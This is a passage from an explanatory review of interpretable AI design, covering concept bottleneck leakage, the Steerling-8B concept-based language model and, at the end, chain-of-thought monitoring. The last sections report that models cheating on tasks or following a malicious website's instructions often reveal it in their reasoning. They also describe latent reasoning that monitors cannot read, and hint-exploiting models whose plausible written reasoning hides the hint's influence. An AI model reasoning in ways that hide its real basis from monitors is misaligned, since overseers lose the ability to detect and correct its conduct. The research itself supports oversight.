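A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had labels for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when both or neither are present, but when only one is, the answer depends on the third. A model that knows only the two true labels can therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third concept.

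Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model an extra, unlabelled unit for the missing concept. The unit didn't reliably learn that concept and sometimes carried information about the labelled ones instead. Training the concepts to be uncorrelated didn't solve the problem, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still reveal a lot about each other.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing what a score reveals with what the true label would reveal. They use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the amount of uncertainty about the answer y, and the mutual information I(c; y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once someone knows c. For concept i, with true label cᵢ and score ĉᵢ, the concepts-task leakage is

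CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Suppose the uncertainty about a knee's grade is 1.5 bits. Knowing whether the knee has a spur removes 0.3 bits, but knowing the model's spur score removes 0.75. The leakage is (0.75 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.3, so the score carries extra information equal to 30% of the total uncertainty.

Their other measure, interconcept leakage, detects scores that reveal more about one another than the true concepts do:

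ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

For example, a spur score might also indicate how narrow the joint is, even in a population where spurs and narrowing are unrelated.

Ordinary accuracy figures don't always reveal these problems. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both models predicted the concepts and the task perfectly. When they replaced every concept score with its true value, one model's task accuracy stayed perfect while the other's fell to about 33%. Both leakage measures were higher for the model that failed. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the harm done by corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was weakest on real images of skin lesions.

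They identify four main causes of leakage. The first is a low λ, which lets training make the concepts less accurate to improve the answer. The second is a score that can hold more information than its label, such as one that can take any numerical value for a yes-or-no concept. The third is an incomplete list of concepts, which increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The fourth is an answer network too simple for the task, which increased leakage in 7 of 9.

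The last cause creates a dilemma, because a simple answer network is the easiest to read. A weighted sum, for example, can't express the rule that spurs matter only when the joint is also narrow. Joint training can then compensate by distorting the spur score, so the formula is still easy to read but the score it uses is misleading.

Parisini and colleagues therefore advise designers to first train several answer networks of differing complexity on the true concept labels, without the images. If even the complex networks do badly, the list of concepts is incomplete, and the designers should add concepts or conclude that the task doesn't suit a bottleneck. If only the complex networks do well, a linear formula will encourage leakage. The designers should then choose scores no richer than the labels, and they should use the two measures to set λ, since too high a value can also harm training.

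The safest option is to train the networks independently and round each score to 0 or 1, so that 0.83 and 0.97 both become 1. Both measures were close to zero for such models, but they lose accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Rounding may not fully solve the problem, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about simple images.

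### Repairs and what they give up

Many designers have tried to recover the lost accuracy by letting more information through. Concept embedding models replace each score with a vector, meaning a list of numbers. For each concept, the network produces one vector for "present", v⁺, one for "absent", v⁻, and a probability p. The answer network receives the mixture

p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

A person corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0. But the network computes both vectors from the image, and nothing limits them to the concept's meaning. Parisini and colleagues cite a result in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged, so most of the named concepts can't have been necessary for the answer. This makes it hard to accept the claim in Gao and colleagues' survey that the design preserves the clear attribution of a bottleneck.

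Corrections can also improve these models' predictions for the wrong reason. Training includes simulated corrections, which can teach the network to put more information about the answer into whichever vector matches the true label. Setting p correctly then improves the prediction by selecting the more informative vector, whatever the concept means. Improvement after corrections is therefore weak evidence that such a model uses its concepts as labelled.

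Adding a side channel does not change the concept scores, but the channel may carry the same concepts. If a radiologist sets "spurs" to 0 but the side channel still carries evidence of one, the prediction may hardly change. Gao and colleagues describe a language model whose designers used adversarial training to remove concept information from its side channel. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts extra information about the answer if the concept list is incomplete and designers control that information well, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable.

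The most convenient fix uses no human labels. A language model writes the list of concepts, and a vision-language model, trained to match images with text, scores how well each concept fits an image. This allows lists of thousands of concepts, but nobody has checked whether the scores are right for each image.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, tested this kind of scoring on birds, using 312 attributes that people had already labelled. The vision-language models were barely better than guessing at which attributes a bird had, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.57. Models built on their scores could still identify species very well:

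| Source of concept scores | Correct species | Attributes marked per photo | Marked attributes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 83.2% | about 51 | 15.3% |
| Network trained on human labels | 77.5% | about 11 | 53.8% |

A wrongly assigned concept can improve accuracy if the model assigns it consistently. If a model marks "red bill" for nearly every flycatcher and few other birds, this helps identify flycatchers even if their bills are black. The bottleneck's concepts then carry information that their English names don't describe. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels, but such errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference between the two models.

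Panousis and Marcos propose judging models by the harmonic mean of accuracy, the share of marked concepts that are right, and the share of concepts left unmarked. This combined score is low if any one of the three is low. The vision-language model in the table scores 0.33 and the other model 0.72. They also showed 50 people the marked concepts for a series of images and asked whether the model had probably classified each image correctly. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with its combined score (0.97), but almost as strongly with the share of right concepts alone (0.94). These correlations don't show whether people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

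### Do concepts improve people's decisions?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test, with 705 people. Some judged whether emails were fraudulent, and others told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items with one of four levels of help. The model used six concepts and was right about eight of the ten items.

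| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answer. Adding concepts raised accuracy by another two to four percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant in either task. In the email task, though, concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people's judgements were right 68% of the time with concepts shown, compared with 55% when they saw only its answer.

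About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Without them, that group's accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, just significantly better than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). This may be because the people who used the controls were more careful. Bogani and colleagues point out that leaving out people who never changed the concepts made no difference on emails, which is some evidence against this explanation. They conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to check and people actively use them. For example, it is easier to check whether a bird has a striped chest than whether an email creates "time pressure".

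Experts have benefited less from making corrections. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. Those who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, but the sample was far too small to detect a modest benefit. Clinicians agreed with the model's first answer on 66% of the images where they changed a concept, close to its accuracy of 70%, and on 82% of the others. Changing concepts may have made them more appropriately sceptical, or they may have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed.

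Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model's advice. Showing people the model's concepts improved their play, but letting them change the concept values brought no significant further gain and sometimes led them to trust the model too much. In both studies, people's changes often made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's answer. The main exception was a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. These results are much less encouraging than those from Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections.

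Clinicians often like concept explanations. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found six studies of them. In the largest, 46 participants across six hospitals judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases, but this doesn't establish that their decisions improved. Seven radiologists who used interactive concepts on prostate scans reported better understanding and scored the scans more accurately. Two other studies, with ten radiologists each, found little value in explanations that highlight parts of the image, but the studies' designs differed too much for a direct comparison.

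### Paying for labels and choosing concepts

Labelling all 112 attributes in all 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million judgements. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* likewise describes the labelling burden in medicine as substantial. Koh and colleagues suggest that needing fewer images can partly offset this work, because their sequential knee model needed only about a quarter as many X-rays as the ordinary network. But the bottleneck model still needs more labels in total. Giving 1,000 X-rays one grade each would take 1,000 labels, while giving 250 X-rays a grade and ten findings each would take 2,750. The extra labelling is worthwhile when each new image requires another patient and a doctor already has to examine the ones available.

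Choosing concepts is easiest when a profession has already agreed on them, as radiologists have for arthritic knees. Elsewhere, designers can ask people to compare examples and describe the differences, but the answers may not work well for a model. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which people chose widely varying concepts, and a model performed worse with those concepts than with the ones it had detected itself.

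The length of the list is also a compromise, because a short list is easier to check but more likely to omit something the answer depends on, which encourages leakage. Furby and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer to see no more than 32 concepts, and Bogani and colleagues used only six to keep the task manageable. The compromise is much harder for Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled concepts, because text can be about anything.

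## Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled concepts

The company Guide Labs used a language model to produce a list of concepts broad enough for general text, then trained a new model to base its predictions partly on those concepts. Guide Labs announced the new model in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026). It has about 8 billion parameters, and its weights are public. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) later published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. According to Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Steerling-8B is the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

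### Labelling the training text

Guide Labs' labelling system, Atlas, cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks. The language model Mistral-Small wrote tags for each chunk. For a passage about cartoon characters fishing, the tags included "anime", "fishing-techniques" and "lighthearted".

This produced about 14 million different tags, many with nearly the same meaning. A program sorted them into 80,000 groups, putting "missing pet" with "missing dog", for example. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, used Mistral-Small to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts. Adding short lists of concepts covering tone, demographic references and AI alignment brought the total to 33,732.

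The team then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to new text, and ran it on 11 billion chunks containing 1.5 trillion tokens. Labelling these by hand would have taken about 370 trillion yes-or-no judgements. The automatic labels are rough. They scored 2.94 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a concept is weakly present and 3 moderately present. These ratings came from Mistral-Small, which had also helped create the concept vocabulary, so they were not fully independent. However, people who rated small samples from earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

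Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in text with that label. Nine people who saw only these words judged that they formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated how well several names fitted the list, without knowing where each name came from.

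| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person who had seen the words | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library catalogue | 2.08 |

The Atlas names were at least as good as those people wrote. But the study covered only 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the list, and it tested the labels, not Steerling-8B. The model could still use a concept called "ranked-choice ballot counting" for something else.

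### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B is a transformer that generates text by diffusion. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, beginning with the one it is most confident about, rather than writing from left to right one token at a time. During training, a program hides some of the tokens in a text and adjusts the model so that it can restore them.

For each position, the transformer's 32 layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary model, h goes straight to the output layer, which scores every possible token. Guide Labs inserted a concept module between the two, which splits h into three lists and adds them up again:

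h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ comes from the labelled concepts, which Guide Labs calls "known", and û comes from "unknown" concepts, which have no labels and get their content from training. The residual, ε, is whatever k̂ and û do not capture.

Each known concept i has a list of numbers, Kᵢ, which stays fixed after training. A small network takes h as input and outputs an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each known concept, and k̂ is the sum of kᵢ × Kᵢ over the known concepts. The unknown part works the same way, but has 101,196 concepts, three times as many as the known part. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one token.

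The output layer has a list of numbers W_y for each token y. It multiplies this by the hidden state, entry by entry, and adds up the results, so the token's score splits exactly into three terms:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 2). The concept "medicine" has the list (2, 0) and an activation of 0.9, so it contributes (1.8, 0). "Law" has (0, 1) and an activation of 0.5, so it contributes (0, 0.5). One unknown concept contributes (0.8, 0.8), which leaves a residual of (0.4, 0.7). If the output layer's list is (1, 0) for "hospital" and (0, 1) for "court", the scores are:

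| Part | "hospital" | "court" |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.8 | 0 |
| Law | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unknown concept | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Total without medicine | 1.2 | 2.0 |

If these were the only two tokens, "hospital" would have a probability of e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%. Setting only the activation of "medicine" to zero lowers this to 31%.

The residual must stay fixed during such an edit. It is defined as h − k̂ − û, so recalculating it after the edit would add back exactly what the edit removed, and the output wouldn't change. Barbiero writes out the architecture in about 30 lines of code, in which one line subtracts the concepts from the hidden state and the next adds them back.

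This also means that an exact split is not evidence of a good explanation. If someone replaced the list for "medicine" with random numbers, the residual would adjust and the columns would still add up to 3.0 and 2.0. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large residual would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter design in which the output layer received only k̂ + û, so all information had to pass through known or unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because a smaller model trained without it did much worse. In a test called HellaSwag, that model chose the right ending for about 31% of the passages, compared with 36% for a model with the residual and 25% for guessing.

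### Four losses

Since the split is exact whatever the concepts mean, training has to make them meaningful. The program minimises a sum of four losses:

L = L_language + λ₁ × L_concept + λ₂ × L_reconstruction + λ₃ × L_independence

Steerling-8B uses a weight λ of 1 for each of the last three.

The language loss is the usual error in restoring hidden tokens. The concept loss compares the activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't show which token the concept appears at, so the program calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once. If the concept's activations at three hidden tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes the probability towards 1 if the chunk has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't, even when the concept is present but Atlas missed it.

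The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the correct known concepts, so little should be left for the residual. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts. Without it, an unknown concept could duplicate "medicine", and suppressing the labelled concept would leave the copy in place.

Guide Labs took further measures against leakage. Early in training, the output layer always received a known part calculated from the Atlas labels instead of the model's own activations, much as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. The share of training that used the labels then fell to half, and to zero by the end of a later stage called mid-training, because the finished model has to work without labels. Guide Labs also randomly removed some of the residual during training, and in mid-training added a penalty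 for correlation between the residual and the known concepts.

These steps probably reduce leakage but can't rule it out. The independence loss detects only linear relationships, and removing those wasn't enough to prevent leakage in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments. Madsen and colleagues reply that their output layer is linear, so dividing the score fairly requires only linear independence. That is a reasonable argument about the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the labels are accurate. Parisini and colleagues' measures test for leakage directly, but none of Madsen and colleagues' four interpretability measures does.

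### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if it meets five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how much a change to them will alter a score, within a chosen tolerance.
3. Validity: training prepared the model for changes of that kind.
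4. Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

Leakage breaks the fourth condition without affecting the first three. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The explanation would correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, but the variable's label would be incomplete.

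The concept module satisfies the first two conditions automatically for edits made inside it, since removing a contribution of 1.8 lowers the score by 1.8. This guarantee covers only the immediate effect on one token. Once the text contains "court" instead of "hospital", later tokens may change in ways the sum doesn't predict. The other conditions need evidence, and whether the coverage condition is met also depends on the chosen threshold.

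The definition doesn't require the whole model to be understandable. Madsen and colleagues describe it as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", and Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary for the public, calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model". The concept module contains about 4% of the model's parameters. The transformer below it sets how active each concept is, and is as opaque as any other transformer. A reader can learn that the concept "medicine" raised the score of "hospital", but not why the transformer made that concept active, or whether the passage was in fact about medicine.

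Guide Labs also traces outputs to the prompt and to the training data. To trace an output to the prompt, a program estimates how much the output would change if a word were replaced with a blank. This method suits the model because it was trained throughout on text with blanks. To trace an output to the training data, the program retrieves similar passages. Guide Labs said in its February announcement that these passages "drove" the output, but in the technical report it claims only that they are similar.

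### How much the concepts carry

The concepts' share of a prediction is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

For "hospital" in the example, this is (1.8 + 0.8) / 3.0, or 87%. Steerling-8B averaged 85% after its main training, 88% after mid-training and 89% after learning to follow instructions. Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. Removing the residual after training is easier than training without one, because the transformer has already learned with it.

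These figures combine the known and unknown concepts. The example would still give 87% if the labelled concepts contributed 0.1 and the unknown one 2.5, although a reader would then understand almost none of the prediction. Any name given to an unknown concept after training would be a post-hoc explanation. Madsen and colleagues don't report the known concepts' share separately, although it matters more than the combined share because unknown concepts outnumber known ones three to one.

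The formula can also overstate the concepts' influence because it ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the known part adds 5, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91%, even though the known and unknown parts cancel out and the final score comes entirely from the residual.

There is better evidence that the known concepts roughly match their names. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting them in new text, though the correct answers presumably came from Atlas. Madsen and colleagues also took a sample of concepts, listed the tokens each one promotes most, and had Mistral-Small rate how well those tokens matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match with many unrelated tokens and 4 means a good match with a few. This result is more convincing because no loss in the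 main training run directly optimised for that match.

### Editing concepts

If the concepts work as labelled, activating one should change what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 random concepts by adding each concept's direction to the transformer's hidden states. Mistral-Small rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how good the writing was, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

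| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Concept added, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Concept added, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Adding the concept directly made it appear more strongly than asking for it in the prompt did, but it also made the writing worse. After the main training, about a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers added them. Madsen and colleagues think this is because the model had never been exposed to such changes. They therefore used part of mid-training to train the model to respond to them. This helped, but the combined score only matched what a prompt had achieved before mid-training.

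To suppress a concept, Guide Labs sets its activation to zero, pushes the hidden states away from it, and lowers the scores of tokens that the concept makes more likely. It takes the last two steps because the transformer may have used the same information elsewhere. The team tried subtracting the concept's direction from the output, but this also raised the scores of tokens that point the opposite way. With a concept about publishing, for example, the model favoured unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The program now changes only the scores of tokens that the concept makes more likely.

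This could help keep a subject out of a model's answers, but it is weak evidence that the original explanation was right. Lowering the scores of medical words would reduce medical text even if the "medicine" concept had played no part in producing it.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

Ismail and colleagues compared models with and without the concept module at three sizes, for both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right ones. They described interpretability as a "fixed tax", meaning a small penalty that doesn't grow as models get larger. Madsen and colleagues repeated the comparison with more runs. They trained models of different sizes at each of several training budgets and estimated the lowest loss achievable with each budget.

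They describe this evidence as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but models with and without the module can be compared directly over only one. The models without the module used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and those with it used between 10¹⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁰, so the ranges overlap only from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, and there is no equivalent model without the module.

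In these experiments, the module's penalty to the loss didn't grow with compute. According to the fitted curves, ten times as much compute lowered the loss of diffusion models by about 15% with the module and 11% without it. For left-to-right models, the figures were 15% and 13%. If these curves continued, the penalty would shrink and the module would eventually lower the loss, which is unlikely. Madsen and colleagues explain that the module holds back very small models because it makes up about 89% of the smallest one. Much of the apparent catching up is probably due to the module making up a smaller share of larger models.

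They also used the small models to forecast Steerling-8B's loss. The forecast was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, so the model gave the right token about 10% less probability than expected (as a geometric average). This is fairly accurate, given that the model was trained with about 250 times the largest experimental budget. It suggests that developers can plan such models, but it doesn't measure how much the module reduced performance.

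The experiments are good evidence that the penalty doesn't rise quickly with model size, but they leave considerable uncertainty about larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than 20 times as many as Steerling-8B, and some openly available models now have around a trillion. Madsen and colleagues calculate that the module would make up less than 1% of a leading model if the list of concepts stayed the same. But a more capable model may need a longer list, and they hope to reach millions of concepts.

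They also found that their four measures of interpretability improved with compute. These measured how well the model detected the labelled concepts, kept the known and unknown parts independent, sent predictions through concepts, and matched concepts to suitable tokens. They didn't test whether people understood the larger models better, so their conclusion that a model becomes easier to understand as it grows goes too far. The improvement was also uneven. The independence measure, for which lower is better, rose sharply late in the main training, fell to 1.55 after mid-training, and rose again to 2.86 when the model learned to follow instructions.

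### Steerling-8B against other models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks and the other six models averaged 57.8%, so its score was about 11% lower in relative terms. The last column leaves out the two mathematics tests.

| Model | Training compute | All seven tests | Five tests without mathematics |
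|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6% | 61.8% |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3% | 64.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4% | 70.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall because of its scores on mathematics tests, a subject its mid-training had emphasised. Without the mathematics tests, it came last. LLaDA, the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model, scored ten percentage points higher with about twice the compute. The gap was wider among versions trained to follow instructions, where Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests, against an average of 45.4% for five other models.

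The concept module may account for little of this shortfall. The other models had more compute and different training data, and Guide Labs made mistakes unrelated to concepts. Late in the main training, the program hid too many tokens at once, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained too little mathematics and code. Mid-training repaired some of the damage. To measure the module's effect on performance, someone would have to train the same 8-billion-parameter model without it.

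### Related designs and outside tests

In the Backpack model, an earlier design that Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, each word has several "sense vectors", and the model adds up those of the words so far with weights that depend on the context. A sense vector points in the same direction wherever the word appears, so people can study it once, but they have to work out its meaning after training. CB-LLM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, starts with named concepts, as Steerling-8B does. Its designers used ChatGPT to write a separate list of concepts for each task, such as sport and business for classifying news. Madsen and colleagues think such lists are high in quality but far too narrow for training a general model.

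Most of the evidence about Steerling-8B comes from Guide Labs itself. One outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), changed Steerling-8B's concept activations directly and also tested interventions on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Its subtitle gives the overall conclusion that such methods "cannot correct language model errors". However, the study describes all 33,732 of Steerling-8B's concepts as medical, when only about 8% are, which casts some doubt on how well the researchers understood what they were changing.

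*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which Barbiero co-wrote, tested Steerling's design but not Steerling-8B itself. The researchers trained four kinds of interpretable language model from scratch, including an imitation of Steerling. Changing a concept affected predictions least in the imitation. The researchers weren't neutral, because one of the other three models was their own proposal. The result also may not carry over to Steerling-8B, which was specially trained to respond to such changes. The researchers' proposal isolates the residual so that it can't affect the interpretable part of the model. It also trains the model so that changing a concept moves the full prediction in the same way as the interpretable part's prediction, which keeps the residual from absorbing the change.

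## Keeping a model's reasoning in words

Guide Labs chose Steerling-8B's concepts before training it. A looser restriction leaves the concepts to the model but requires it to write its intermediate results in ordinary language. Most language models that solve hard problems already work roughly this way. Before answering, they write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens. Developers adopted the method because it produced better answers, with readable reasoning as an added benefit.

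### Why long reasoning ends up in the text

A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, for the current token or for earlier ones, so the top layer's result can't return to the bottom layer for more processing. Only the token the model writes goes back to the bottom layer, on the next pass.

Suppose a puzzle lists who holds whose key (Ann's is with Ben, Ben's is with Cara, and so on, in jumbled order) and asks who is ten steps along the chain from Ann. If each layer can follow one step and the model has four layers, one pass through the network reaches the fourth person after Ann. The model writes down that name and starts the second pass from it, which reaches the eighth person. It writes down that name too, and the third pass reaches the tenth. A reader sees only two of the nine intermediate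 names, because the model computed the other seven inside the network without writing them down.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons for reading this text. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes. The first follows from the architecture, but the second depends on the model's habit of using words in their ordinary senses, since it could in principle write "apple" to mean Cara. Models learn this habit from human text, and a penalty for departing from a reference model, like the one that kept Diplodocus close to human play, can reinforce it.

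Written reasoning passes Gao and colleagues' test for interpretability by design when the model depends on it. If someone replaces the fourth name in the puzzle with another, the final answer should change. On an easy question, the model may write steps it doesn't need, so changing them may have no effect.

### Reasoning without words

In latent reasoning, instead of choosing a token, the model feeds the hidden state from its last layer back in as the next input, sometimes after a small transformation. Choosing one of 131,072 possible tokens conveys at most 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072, while a hidden state of 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits. A model is unlikely to use all of that capacity. It can still pass on more information per step and so take fewer steps, but people can't read what it passes on.

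A looped model still writes tokens but does more work before each one. It runs some or all of its layers several times, sending the output of the last looped layer back to the first:

effective depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers

Ouro-2.6B, an open model from ByteDance, runs its 48 layers four times, which gives an effective depth of 192. In the key puzzle, a four-layer model that looped three times could follow 12 steps in one pass, so it could answer without writing down any names.

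Looping mainly saves memory. Running the same 48 layers four times takes about as much arithmetic as running 192 different layers once, but the model stores only a quarter as many layer weights. Looping can also reduce total computation if a smaller model becomes good enough for the job or the model writes less. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the commercial appeal as getting more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

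Latent reasoning lowers accuracy, at least in small models. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Two of them, CODI and SIM-CoT, reason in hidden states and learned to do so from versions that write out their steps. SIM-CoT also has a decoder trained to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding hidden state.

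| Reasoning | Grade-school maths | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Latent, CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |
| Written | 61.9% | 62.9% |

In maths, latent reasoning achieved most of the improvement that written reasoning did. On common-sense questions, every kind of reasoning lowered scores. Those questions evidently didn't need many serial steps, so the models didn't have to write out the important part of their work.

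### The warning of July 2025

Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. It was already useful because when models cheated on a task or followed a malicious website's instructions, their reasoning often revealed it, with phrases such as "Let's hack". An automated monitor can search for such passages and block the action or refer it to a person.

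The paper lists several ways a model's written reasoning could become a less useful record of how it decides. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers, training does less to keep the reasoning in plain English. Rewarding reasoning for being short or inoffensive could make it less accurate. Rewarding the style of the final answer alone can also affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. A model with latent reasoning, which takes place in internal activations instead of words, might not need to write its reasoning down at all.

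The researchers advised developers to measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and use them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version if a model's reasoning became unreadable, or explain in the system card why it had adopted an opaque architecture. But the researchers thought a developer could reasonably supervise the reasoning if that made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. They did not recommend showing the reasoning to users, since that could put pressure on developers to make it look safe.

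### Comparing written and latent reasoning

Ferreira and colleagues tested how much worse a monitor performs without the text of a model's reasoning. They added a hint to each question, such as a user's guess at the answer, and asked whether a monitor could tell when the hint had changed the model's answer. The hints were always correct, because a monitor could have caught a model using a wrong hint just by seeing it give the hinted answer. The researchers first trained the models to exploit hints, because some hardly did so otherwise.

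One kind of monitor was a language model trained to judge the text. For the latent models, it read a rough translation of the hidden states, made by applying the output layer to them and listing the tokens they favoured. Another was a probe that read activations at the answer. The table gives each monitor's AUC for telling answers that depended on the hint from those that didn't, on questions from datasets it hadn't trained on.

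| Reasoning | Maths, text | Maths, probe | Social questions, text | Social questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Written | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Latent, CODI | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. The first row supports this conclusion, since a monitor that saw the answer but not the reasoning did almost as well on maths as one that read the written steps. The monitor without the reasoning may have learned which answers such a small model was unlikely to reach by itself.

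However, the probe's lead is less useful in practice than it looks. The probe learned from examples labelled for exactly this behaviour, which a developer worried about something unforeseen would not have. An off-the-shelf language model, given only instructions to look for reliance on the hint, scored 0.87 on the same maths questions by reading the written reasoning. Nobody has tested whether these results carry over to large models, which write far longer chains of thought.

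### Text that reads well but didn't matter

In the maths test, a model that relied on a hint usually contradicted its own written reasoning. It might work out that a job takes 40 days and then answer 60 because the user had suggested 60. When the hint had changed the answer, the answer contradicted the last written step 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise.

On common-sense questions, the model could write a plausible argument for whichever answer it was going to give. When the hint had changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in only 26% of cases, compared with 7% otherwise. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the hint-driven cases with reasoning from random other questions, the monitor's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82. So the original reasoning had made the hint's influence harder to detect because it fitted the answer so well.

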